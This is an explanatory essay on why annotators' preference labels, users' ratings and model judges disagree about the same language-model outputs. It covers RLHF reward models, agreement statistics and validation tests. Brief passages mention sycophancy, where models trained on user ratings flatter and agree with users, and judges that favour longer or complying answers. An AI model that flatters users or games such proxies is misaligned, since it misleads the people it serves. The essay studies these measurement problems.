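# Why preference labels, user helpfulness ratings and model judgements disagree about the same language-model outputs

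## Preference labels, user ratings and model judgements

Developers of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly use three methods to tell better answers from worse ones. They pay annotators to compare responses, collect reactions from people who use the product, and have another model judge the responses. The results guide training, feed into public rankings of models and help determine which new versions are released. Developers and researchers often substitute one of these signals for another, usually because it is cheaper or easier to get, even though the signals frequently disagree about the same responses.

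An invented example helps to distinguish preference labels, user ratings and model judgements. The owner of a small shop keeps a spreadsheet of sales dates and amounts, and she asks a chatbot how to add up only the sales from March. Response A consists of two sentences and a correct formula, which sums every amount dated on or after 1 March and before 1 April. Response B is a page long. It explains each part of its formula, offers a second method in case the first gives trouble, and ends by wishing her luck with the business. But its formula uses 31 March as the cutoff instead of 1 April, so it leaves out sales from the last day of the month. Someone reading quickly could easily miss this error.

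### The three signals

A *preference label* is a record that an annotator chose one of two or more responses to the same prompt (the text the user typed in), or rated one above another. The annotator is usually a contractor who has never met the shop owner and will never open her spreadsheet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected these labels. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI told the contractors in writing to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and in close calls to pick the output they would rather get back if they had brought the task to a customer assistant themselves. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling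 for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. So a contractor who noticed the missing day in response B might have labelled the same pair one way for training and the other way for evaluation.

Annotators are typically asked just "which output is better", with limited instructions, according to Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. The answer format varies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won. The resulting label doesn't include the reason for the choice or show that the chosen response is correct. Lambert points out that the chosen response is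 often just better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

Sometimes the person who asked the question also supplies the label, as on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues built to rank models by visitors' votes (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one, declares a tie, or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

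A *helpfulness rating* is a person's report, by score, thumb or comment, of how helpful a response was. It is a first-party rating if it comes from the person who had the need, here the shop owner, and a third-party rating if it comes from someone who only reads the exchange. Unlike the contractor, the owner has no rating instructions and normally sees one response, so her thumbs-up for B doesn't show whether she would prefer it to A. She also knows what her spreadsheet looks like and how much of a hurry she is in. But she asked partly because she needed help with the formula, so she may be poorly placed to spot an error in it.

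Users also leave most responses unrated. In Meta's chatbot, a user can hold a finger on a response to give it a heart, but only about one message in a thousand receives one (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the hearts and counted every response without one as a zero, so the training data didn't distinguish a delighted user who didn't react from an annoyed one. Whether users rate a response also depends on when it comes in the conversation. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chat models on live traffic, users often skip the thumb button when the model asks a clarifying question and press it for the concrete answer that follows. They also tend to press it at the end of a conversation.

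Companies use these ratings at several stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures in the company's A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version before release. OpenAI also monitors user feedback after release, and for one update in April 2025 it added the thumbs ratings as a training signal.

A *model judgement* is a machine's verdict on a response. The machine may be a *model judge*, a language model that receives the question, one or more responses, and an instruction to assess them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) told the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let the order or length of the responses influence the result. The model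 then writes a short explanation and chooses response A, response B or a tie. In other versions, the model grades a single response from 1 to 10, or receives a correct reference answer to check against.

The machine may instead be a *reward model*, which developers train, usually on preference labels, to give a response a numerical score. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for machine judges, distinguishes pairwise model judges, which evaluate both responses together, from reward models, which score each response separately so that the higher score wins. Neither has any information about the shop owner beyond what she typed. Developers who want to compare many versions of a model on thousands of prompts still use machines for most of the work, because people are slow and expensive.

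### How choices become scores

Preference labels owe much of their importance to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that Lambert breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them. Finally they have the language model write new responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In this way a few thousand judgements can shape answers to questions that no annotator ever saw. The step from choices to scores uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and sets the probability that a judge prefers B to A at

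$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,B)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If B leads by 1 it is about 73%, and if B leads by 2, about 88%. The gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks B, so if seven of ten annotators chose B for the shop owner, the gap that fits best is $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. To train the reward model, developers minimise

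$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

averaged over all the labelled pairs. This quantity is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2, so training pushes the scores toward the order that the annotators gave.

Only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every response's score changes none of them, so a high score alone can't show that a response is good. The model also assumes that each response has a single underlying strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. Seven annotators who always prefer a full explanation and three who always prefer brevity produce the same gap as ten who all lean slightly toward B. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". According to Arena's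 *FAQ*, the site applies the same statistics to whole models, counting each vote as a win or loss for the model that wrote the answer, much as in chess ratings.

### Measured benefit

None of this records what happened in the spreadsheet. *Measured benefit* is what a response did for the person using it, observed from outside, such as a correct answer, time saved or material learned. Measuring it for the shop owner would mean checking whether the cell shows the true total for March and how long she took to get it. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) did roughly this when they gave people step-by-step plans for maths and trivia questions and logged whether each person answered correctly on the first try and how many seconds it took.

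The contractor labels A and B without testing either formula, and the model judge works only from the text. The owner may try the formula before rating it, but her rating still reflects what she believes about the result. If she used B, she sees a plausible number in the cell and has no reason to suspect that a day is missing.

Measuring benefit takes much more effort than collecting clicks, and some requests leave little to observe. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where no fact settles which is better. If someone asked for such a poem to enjoy it, their preference is almost the same thing as the benefit. Preference and benefit can differ for requests like the shop owner's, where the reader can like an answer that doesn't work.

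### The substitution argument

People who use preference labels or model judgements to measure helpfulness seldom argue for the step at length, but some state it openly. Zheng and colleagues called human preferences "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility" in open-ended conversation, and proposed model judges as a way to approximate those preferences. OpenAI wrote that it treats its offline evaluations, the tests it runs on fixed datasets before release, as a proxy for how useful a model is to its users. Spelled out in full, the reasoning needs four premises:

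1. A preference label records a preference that the annotator holds.
2. An outside reader's preference matches that of the person who asked.
3. A response that people judge helpful does help.
4. A model judge reproduces the relevant human verdict.

If all four premises hold, a developer can read a model judge's verdict as a measure of what helps users. This is the *substitution argument*. Any one premise could be false while the other three are true, and that can be enough to make the conclusion fail. The shop owner's question illustrates this.

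An annotator might choose response B without preferring it. On the fortieth pair of the afternoon, she may think both formulas look fine and pick B because it is on the left and the scale has no middle point. Or she may prefer A but choose B because the instructions reward thorough explanations. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference data are judgements made under instructions and time pressure, so they are not ground truth in the way that the labels in a mathematical dataset are.

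Suppose the annotator sincerely likes B because it teaches the reader something. The owner would have picked A, because she has her accountant on the phone and wants a formula she can paste. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this risk in their own work, since their contractors had not written the prompts and could misread what the user intended. Even an annotator who understands the request may have different priorities from the user. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who reports being tired and unable to concentrate. Careful annotators will choose different replies depending on whether they care most about accuracy, sending people to a doctor or calming them down.

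Arena's design removes this problem because the person who asks the question also votes on the responses, but it may worsen sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with them. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should be kept from labelling the responses for this reason.

Premise 3 fails if the owner reads B, likes it, gives it a thumbs-up and then reports a March total with a day's takings missing. Her label is sincere and she is the right person to rate the response, but it did not help her. Balepur and colleagues point out that standard training methods assume users can identify what helps them. In their experiment, people often preferred plans that did not help them.

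For the last premise, suppose that the annotators and the owner all favour A, and A gives her the right total. A model judge could still choose B, because B's second method and line-by-line explanation count as depth and detail under a prompt like the one Zheng and colleagues wrote. Such disagreement isn't always the model's error. If everyone had chosen B, a model judge that worked through the dates and chose A would have contradicted every human verdict but picked the response that works. Reproducing the human verdict is useful only where that verdict is a good guide, which depends on the other three premises.

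Using annotators' labels to measure help requires the first three premises. Using a vote on Arena doesn't require premise 2. Using the shop owner's thumb rating doesn't either, but it does require premise 3 and the assumption that the rating expresses her honest opinion. Using a model judge that its developers checked only against annotators' labels requires all four premises, and small failures accumulate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four steps independently reverses the choice in one pair out of ten. The judge would then pick the response that helped in about 70 pairs out of 100, counting the cases where two reversals cancel, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

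## Measuring agreement between raters

Testing any link in the substitution argument requires comparing two sets of verdicts on the same responses. The raters may be two annotators, an annotator and a user, or a person and a model judge. The simplest statistic is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which both raters give the same verdict. If two people compare the same 100 pairs of responses and pick the same winner in 70, their raw agreement is 70%.

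How much that 70% means depends on the raters' habits. Two people who toss coins will agree on about half of the pairs. Two people who nearly always pick the longer response, without reading either one, will agree much more often than that. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for such luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, gives the formula

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

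where $P_o$ is the raw agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative if the raters agree less often than chance would have them do.

Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs of responses. If each picks the longer response half the time, chance alone would lead them both to pick the longer one in 25% of pairs and the shorter one in another 25%. Chance agreement, $P_e$, is then 0.50, and kappa is 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. If each instead picks the longer response 80% of the time, $P_e$ rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06. The raters still agree on 70 pairs, but they both pick the longer response in 65 of them and the shorter in 5, and chance alone would give 64 and 4.

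Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave each test question one of two labels. For one language, pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 89% of questions, but Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. When nearly every item belongs under one label, careful and lazy raters produce similar data, and the kappa formula counts most of their agreement as chance. A different correction, Gwet's AC1, gave 0.88 on the same labels. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the split between labels. Researchers often call values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but James notes that these cutoffs are not universally accepted.

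### Ties

Many comparisons let a rater declare a tie. Researchers can keep ties as a third verdict, so that "tie" and "A is better" count as a disagreement and random raters agree a third of the time. Or they can drop every comparison in which either rater declared a tie. Random raters then agree half the time, and the remaining comparisons tend to be easier.

Zheng and colleagues reported both figures in 2023 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. They compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. For answers to the first part of each question, the rates were:

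| Raters | Ties kept | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Two random raters | 33% | 50% |

The paper's main result, agreement of over 80%, comes from the right-hand column, which leaves out ties, about a third of the comparisons. Zheng and colleagues also counted a comparison as a tie if GPT-4's choice changed when they swapped the order of the answers, so dropping ties removed the cases in which GPT-4 was least consistent.

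Ties made an even larger difference in the validation study in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, August 2026). Language models played hotel and restaurant customers with assigned personalities, while other models served them. Two model judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, then chose which of two conversations the customer would have found more satisfying. To check the judges, the researchers paid two annotators to make the same choice for each of 175 pairs.

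With ties included, the judges agreed with the annotators in 59.0% of ratings on average (kappa 0.34), while the annotators agreed with each other on 47.4% of pairs (kappa 0.19). The annotators chose "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, so a judge that never declared a tie could have agreed with at most 78% of them. Gemma 4 declared a tie on 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini on 7.4%. With ties excluded, agreement rose to 76.3% between judges and annotators and 65.1% between annotators. On pairs where the two judges agreed with each other, they matched 83.2% of the annotators' non-tie ratings.

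The judges did well as stand-ins for annotators, but the customers were simulated, and the annotators were guessing how satisfied they would have been. The study therefore supports premise 4, that a judge reproduces human verdicts, but it doesn't show whether outside readers agree with users or whether the service helped anyone.

### Scores instead of choices

When raters give numerical scores, counting exact matches is a crude way to measure agreement, because a 6 and a 7 count as much of a disagreement as a 2 and a 9. Researchers can instead use the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or random error.

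The intraclass correlation has several versions, which can give very different results. Suppose one rater scores five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The ordinary correlation is 1 because the second rater's scores are always two points higher. The intraclass correlation for *consistency* is also 1 because it ignores a constant gap between raters. The version for *absolute agreement* is lower because it includes that gap. Differences between responses contribute a variance of 2.5 and the gap between raters contributes 2, so the result is 2.5/4.5, or 0.56. James also distinguishes the reliability of one rater's score from the reliability of an average over several raters. The average is usually more reliable, so a high figure for a panel of ten doesn't show that any one member's ratings are reliable.

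Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, found that a model judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores without agreeing closely with them. They compared 54 judges with three expert annotators on 1,994 answers, which every rater scored as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, but only 27 of those also agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed among themselves, as measured by kappa. The paper describes a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with people could be 0.95 even though its kappa was only 0.45. That judge could be used to rank answers but not to decide whether one passes a fixed mark.

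### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

On MT-Bench and in the customer conversations, the machines agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. This result can look like an error because many researchers have treated agreement between people as the limit on what a machine can achieve. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

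A judge can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose every pair of responses has a correct verdict, and each annotator independently matches it 80% of the time. Two annotators agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree on 68% of pairs. A judge that always gives the correct verdict agrees with any one annotator on 80% of pairs. Agreement between two annotators is lower because either can make a mistake, while the judge makes none.

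Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, also found in a large set of simulations that models could exceed the level of agreement between humans, especially when annotators were noisy and differed in how they classified things. In *Judge's Verdict*, which tested real model judges, four models agreed with the annotators more closely than the annotators typically agreed with each other, though by tiny margins, with kappas of 0.804 to 0.813 against a human average of 0.801.

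A judge can agree with two annotators more often than they agree with each other, but only up to a limit. Where the annotators disagree, the judge can match at most one of them. If they agree on a share $h$ of pairs, the judge's average agreement with them can't exceed $h + (1-h)/2$. In the study by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, this limit is 73.7%, and the judges reached 59.0%.

A judge that agrees with annotators more often than they agree with each other isn't necessarily more accurate than they are, either. The calculation above assumed that annotators make their mistakes independently. If they all overrate long answers, a judge that does the same will agree with them very often and will be wrong whenever they are.

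### Agreement does not carry over

Suppose a model judge agrees with preference labels on 80% of pairs, and the labels favour the response with the greater measured benefit on 60%. How often does the judge pick the response that helped more?

Suppose the labels are right about benefit on 60 of 100 pairs, each with two possible verdicts, and the judge disagrees with the labels on 20. The judge could then be right on anywhere from 40 to 80 pairs. It is right on 80 if all 20 disagreements fall on pairs the labels got wrong, and on only 40, which is worse than chance, if they all fall on pairs the labels got right. If the disagreements are unrelated to whether the label was right, the judge is right on 56. In general, if two of the three rates of agreement are $a$ and $b$, the third lies between $|a+b-1|$ and $1-|a-b|$.

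The two original figures don't show where in the range from 40% to 80% a particular judge falls. A judge that checks the shop owner's dates would tend toward the top, since it has a good reason when it disagrees with careless labels. A judge that favors long answers could end up near the bottom. The only way to find out is to compare the judge's verdicts directly with measured benefit, even if its 80% agreement with annotators was measured carefully.

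### The alternative annotator test

A researcher who only wants to replace annotators has a narrower problem, which is how close a model must come to people before it can do their job. No standard cutoff exists for kappa or raw agreement, and a score of 66% may be poor on one task and excellent on another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that ends in a yes or a no:

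1. At least three annotators label a sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels the same items.
2. The researchers set one annotator aside. For each item they check whether the model or that annotator better matches the remaining annotators.
3. They calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model. The model "wins" if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$, for the model's lower cost.
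4. They repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the model and the annotator match the other annotators equally well 70 times, the annotator does better 20 times and the model does better 10 times. The annotator then does at least as well as the model on 90% of items, and the model does at least as well as the annotator on 80%. Calderon and colleagues recommend subtracting an allowance of 0.2 from the annotator's share when the annotators are experts, which gives a threshold of 70%. The model passes if the sample is large enough to rule out chance. For crowd workers they recommend 0.1, which gives a threshold of 80%, and the model fails because it must exceed the threshold. A model can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than each expert it was compared with, because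 the allowance treats a small loss in agreement as acceptable in exchange for cheaper labels.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed with some form of prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had seemed to match people. The three experts in the MT-Bench sample agreed on 66% of comparisons (kappa 0.49). GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, matched their majority verdict on 68%, but it didn't win against any of them in the main test. This isn't strong evidence that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the experts, because each comparison had labels from only about two of them. The "remaining annotators" were therefore usually one person, and noisy labels make it hard to establish that anyone has an advantage.

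Other researchers have begun to use the test before relying on a model for a large labelling job. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) wanted to sort thousands of comments on essays into seven types. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators and passed the test on 100 comments. They then checked on 400 more comments that the model's labels led to the same conclusions as human labels. This check is useful because a model can agree with people on most items and still distort the totals.

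The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, which rules out many preference datasets, where a large pool of people label a few pairs each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement among the three labels before and after the swap. The model passes if the swap raises disagreement by no more than about 10%. In trials of 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%), and in 47% when each model used its best prompt.

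Omar and colleagues used photographs with known correct labels to check whether passing reflects accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test is harder to apply to preference data because human raters often agree less. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between model responses, the human labels had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.28, and most of the study's other datasets of preferences over generated content fell below 0.2. The test permits a larger loss when humans disagree more, so a model that answers at random can pass once human agreement drops below about 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Below that, a pass mostly reflects the low agreement between human raters.

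Both tests measure how well a model agrees with the annotators, whatever the annotators are like. Calderon and colleagues proved that for choices between fixed labels, no model can do better on their test than one that always returns the annotators' majority vote. Suppose two of three annotators overlook the missing day in the shop owner's formula. A model that spots it only ties with each annotator on that item, while a model that also overlooks it beats the one annotator who noticed. Omar and colleagues also simulated annotators split into a larger and a smaller group. A model that sided with the larger group usually passed, even though it misrepresented everyone in the smaller one.

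### Single responses and rankings of systems

Developers often only want to know which of two systems is better overall. A judge can get that right even if it is unreliable on individual pairs of responses.

Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on 60% of prompts, and a judge disagrees with them on a random 30% of prompts. The judge will pick X on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of prompts. X's lead is smaller but still clear over a few thousand prompts. Now suppose the judge disagrees with people just as often, but always in favour of Y, perhaps because Y writes longer answers. It will pick X on only 30% of prompts and rank Y above X. Agreement on single pairs is 70% in both cases. Averaging over many prompts removes random errors but not a consistent bias.

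Model judges have often looked better on leaderboards than on single answers. In the 2023 data from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's agreement with people, excluding ties, ranged from 70% for closely matched systems to nearly 100% for systems far apart in quality. The systems' overall win rates were similar whether GPT-4 or people did the judging. These results are more reassuring for someone comparing a strong system with a weak one than for a developer choosing between two versions of the same model, where the gap is small and a slight bias in the judge could decide the result.

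Shoaeinaeini and colleagues found that two model judges agreed little in their raw scores but closely on which personality types gained most from adaptation. Besides choosing between conversations, the judges scored from 1 to 5 how well the system adapted to the customer's personality. Their raw scores for each combination of system, setting and personality had a correlation of 0.15. Gemma 4 gave the lowest score whenever adaptation wasn't explicit, while GPT-5-mini gave credit for being calm and organised. The researchers also measured how much each judge's scores rose when the system was told the customer's personality. Across the ten personality types, the two judges' increases had a correlation of 0.92. Either judge would therefore give nearly the same answer about which customers benefit most from adaptation, but the grade for a single conversation would depend on which judge was used.

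### Random error, different standards and different questions

A rate of agreement is a single number, but raters can disagree for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Raters disagree partly because of random error. A tired annotator misses a wrong date, or chooses arbitrarily between two similar answers, and might choose differently the next day. In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgement when it differed from their own, and these raters were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. A confident explanation may have persuaded some of them, but at least some of the original choices were not firmly held. Collecting more labels per item helps with random error.

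Raters may also apply different standards to the same question. One teacher's 6 is another's 8. Rasch models, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimate this separately from the quality of what is being rated. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied one to social media comments that people and language models had rated for hatefulness on several questions. In their model, the log-odds that rater $j$ gives comment $n$ the response $k$ on question $i$, as opposed to the next milder response, are

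$$\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to get a "yes" on that question, $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity (a higher value means a higher bar for calling something hateful), and $\tau_k$ is the size of the step between neighbouring responses. The models' severity differed systematically from people's, but a scale built only from the models' ratings put the comments in almost the same order as one built from human ratings (rank correlation 0.916). Estimating the difference in severity and subtracting it can correct for it, but collecting more labels from the same raters wouldn't have.

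A rater's severity has little effect on a choice between two responses, since a harsh rater marks both down. The choice still depends on the rater's other standards, such as how large a difference has to be before they stop calling it a tie, or how much a mistake counts against a clear explanation.

Finally, raters may be answering different questions, in which case neither collecting more labels nor adjusting for severity will make them agree. In the customer conversations, two of the three systems began to mirror a customer's hostility when told that the customer was disagreeable. Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini gave the informed systems an average of 3.17 out of 5 for adapting to the customer, compared with 1.29 for systems with no information about personality. But when asked which conversation the customer would find more satisfying, the same two judges preferred the uninformed system by 68%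 to 32%.

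## Whether a preference label records a preference

According to premise 1 of the substitution argument, an annotator who marks response A as better than response B does prefer A. If so, her verdict shouldn't depend much on the question's wording or the day she answers.

### Scores against choices

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the form of the question affects people's judgements. Crowd workers judged 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group scored each response separately from 1 to 7, while another saw both responses together and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers pooled the verdicts of three workers in each group and converted the scores into choices, so that a response with a 6 beat one with a 5. The scores and the direct choices disagreed on 59.4% of pairs.

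That sounds as if a change of format reversed most preferences, but ties account for three quarters of the figure:

| Scores compared with direct choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie under both | 13.3% |
| Equal scores, but a winner in the direct choice | 27.5% |
| Unequal scores, but a tie in the direct choice | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The groups were also made up of different people, who would have disagreed somewhat even if they had all answered the same question. Bansal and colleagues measured this ordinary disagreement by comparing one worker's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above the same way gives 63.1%. Two panels should agree more than a panel and a single worker, so the form of the question probably had some effect, but a much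 smaller one than 59.4% suggests.

Whether people score responses or choose between them could change which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-trained model raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by 11.2 points and the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the choice-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the score-trained model by 5.

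The comparison is cleaner when the same person both ranks and scores the models. For PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described what they wanted from AI, then wrote their own prompts and rated up to four models' answers on a slider. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of them back to talk with four models side by side, then rank and score them. The model with the highest score also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% for a random guess. The model that a participant spoke to first, or talked with most, was their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, though people may start with a model for reasons unrelated to liking it.

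Annotators also change their minds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small retest in which ten people compared the same responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was slight, they did so in 17 of 29 comparisons (58.6%), not far above the 50% expected by chance.

A retest rate of 68% could have two very different explanations. People may have a real preference on every pair but report it correctly only 80% of the time, which gives 68%, as it did for two annotators with that accuracy. Or they may have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, which gives 36% plus half of the remaining 64%, also 68%. Premise 1 is roughly true in the first case but mostly false in the second, because people usually have no preference to report.

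Preference labels may be inconsistent partly because "Which is better?" leaves annotators to decide what counts as better. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators instead rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This is an easier test than picking the same winner twice, but it suggests that people can be consistent when they know what to judge.

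### Why annotators disagree with each other

Disagreement between annotators is weaker evidence against premise 1, because two people can have opposite preferences and both report them honestly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the reasons behind such splits. In MultiPref, where four annotators compared each pair of responses, they found diverging preferences on about 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, the figure was 24%. From a close reading of examples they drew up ten causes, several of which can apply to the same pair:

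| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
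| Errors | 14% | 24% |

Most of these are matters of taste or different readings of the request. Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and sensible people could prefer either response. If the list is right, the labels record real preferences that conflict. But Zhang and colleagues worked out the causes by reading the examples afterwards. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so a disagreement caused by careless clicking can look like a difference in taste about length.

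Standard reward models score pairs of responses that divide annotators almost as decisively as pairs on which annotators agree. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on pooled scores rated the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart when some annotators strongly preferred one response and some the other. When most annotators called the pair a tie, the gap was 0.86. Developers usually keep only the majority's choice, so a vote of three to one looks the same as a unanimous one in the training data. Training on every individual label made the scores less decisive overall, but they still didn't distinguish pairs that divided annotators from pairs on which they agreed.

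Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that predicts the spread of opinion about each response as well as the average. Given one pair of responses from MultiPref that annotators disagreed on and one they agreed on, the model identified the divisive pair about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for a standard reward model and 50% for random guessing.

A model judge named a winner about as often when annotators were sharply split (76.0% of MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%), so its verdicts alone would not show a developer that people had disagreed. The judge also consistently favored certain kinds of response. When annotators disagreed about a pair in which one response complied and the other refused, it chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several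 readings and 6.94 to those that asked the user to clarify.

### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) challenge premise 1 in *Position*. They argue that RLHF depends on three assumptions: people have a preference about a response, the labelling task captures it, and pooling the labels recovers the truth when annotators disagree. Researchers have debated pooling at length, but it is of little use if the labels don't record preferences.

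Behavioural scientists have doubted for decades that people's answers always record preferences. In the 1960s Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later experiments showed that people may choose A over B yet give B a higher number. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators often have real preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect this to be less common on subjects that involve values, such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

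One way to classify preference labels is to place them on a spectrum according to how much each reveals about the annotator's values. At one end is a *non-attitude*, an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to choose something. In the middle is a *constructed preference*, an opinion that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out and might form differently tomorrow. At the other end is a *genuine preference*, which holds over time and across different wordings, and predicts what the person does. A separate category, the *measurement artifact*, covers labels that reflect a fault in the process, such as a misread response.

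To place a label on the spectrum, they propose four checks: repeating the item later, rewording it, swapping the order of the responses, and comparing the annotator's answers to different items about the same value. An answer that changes when the identical item is repeated suggests a non-attitude, while one that changes after a rewording suggests a constructed preference. None of the checks would detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer means "informative", because her answers would be consistent.

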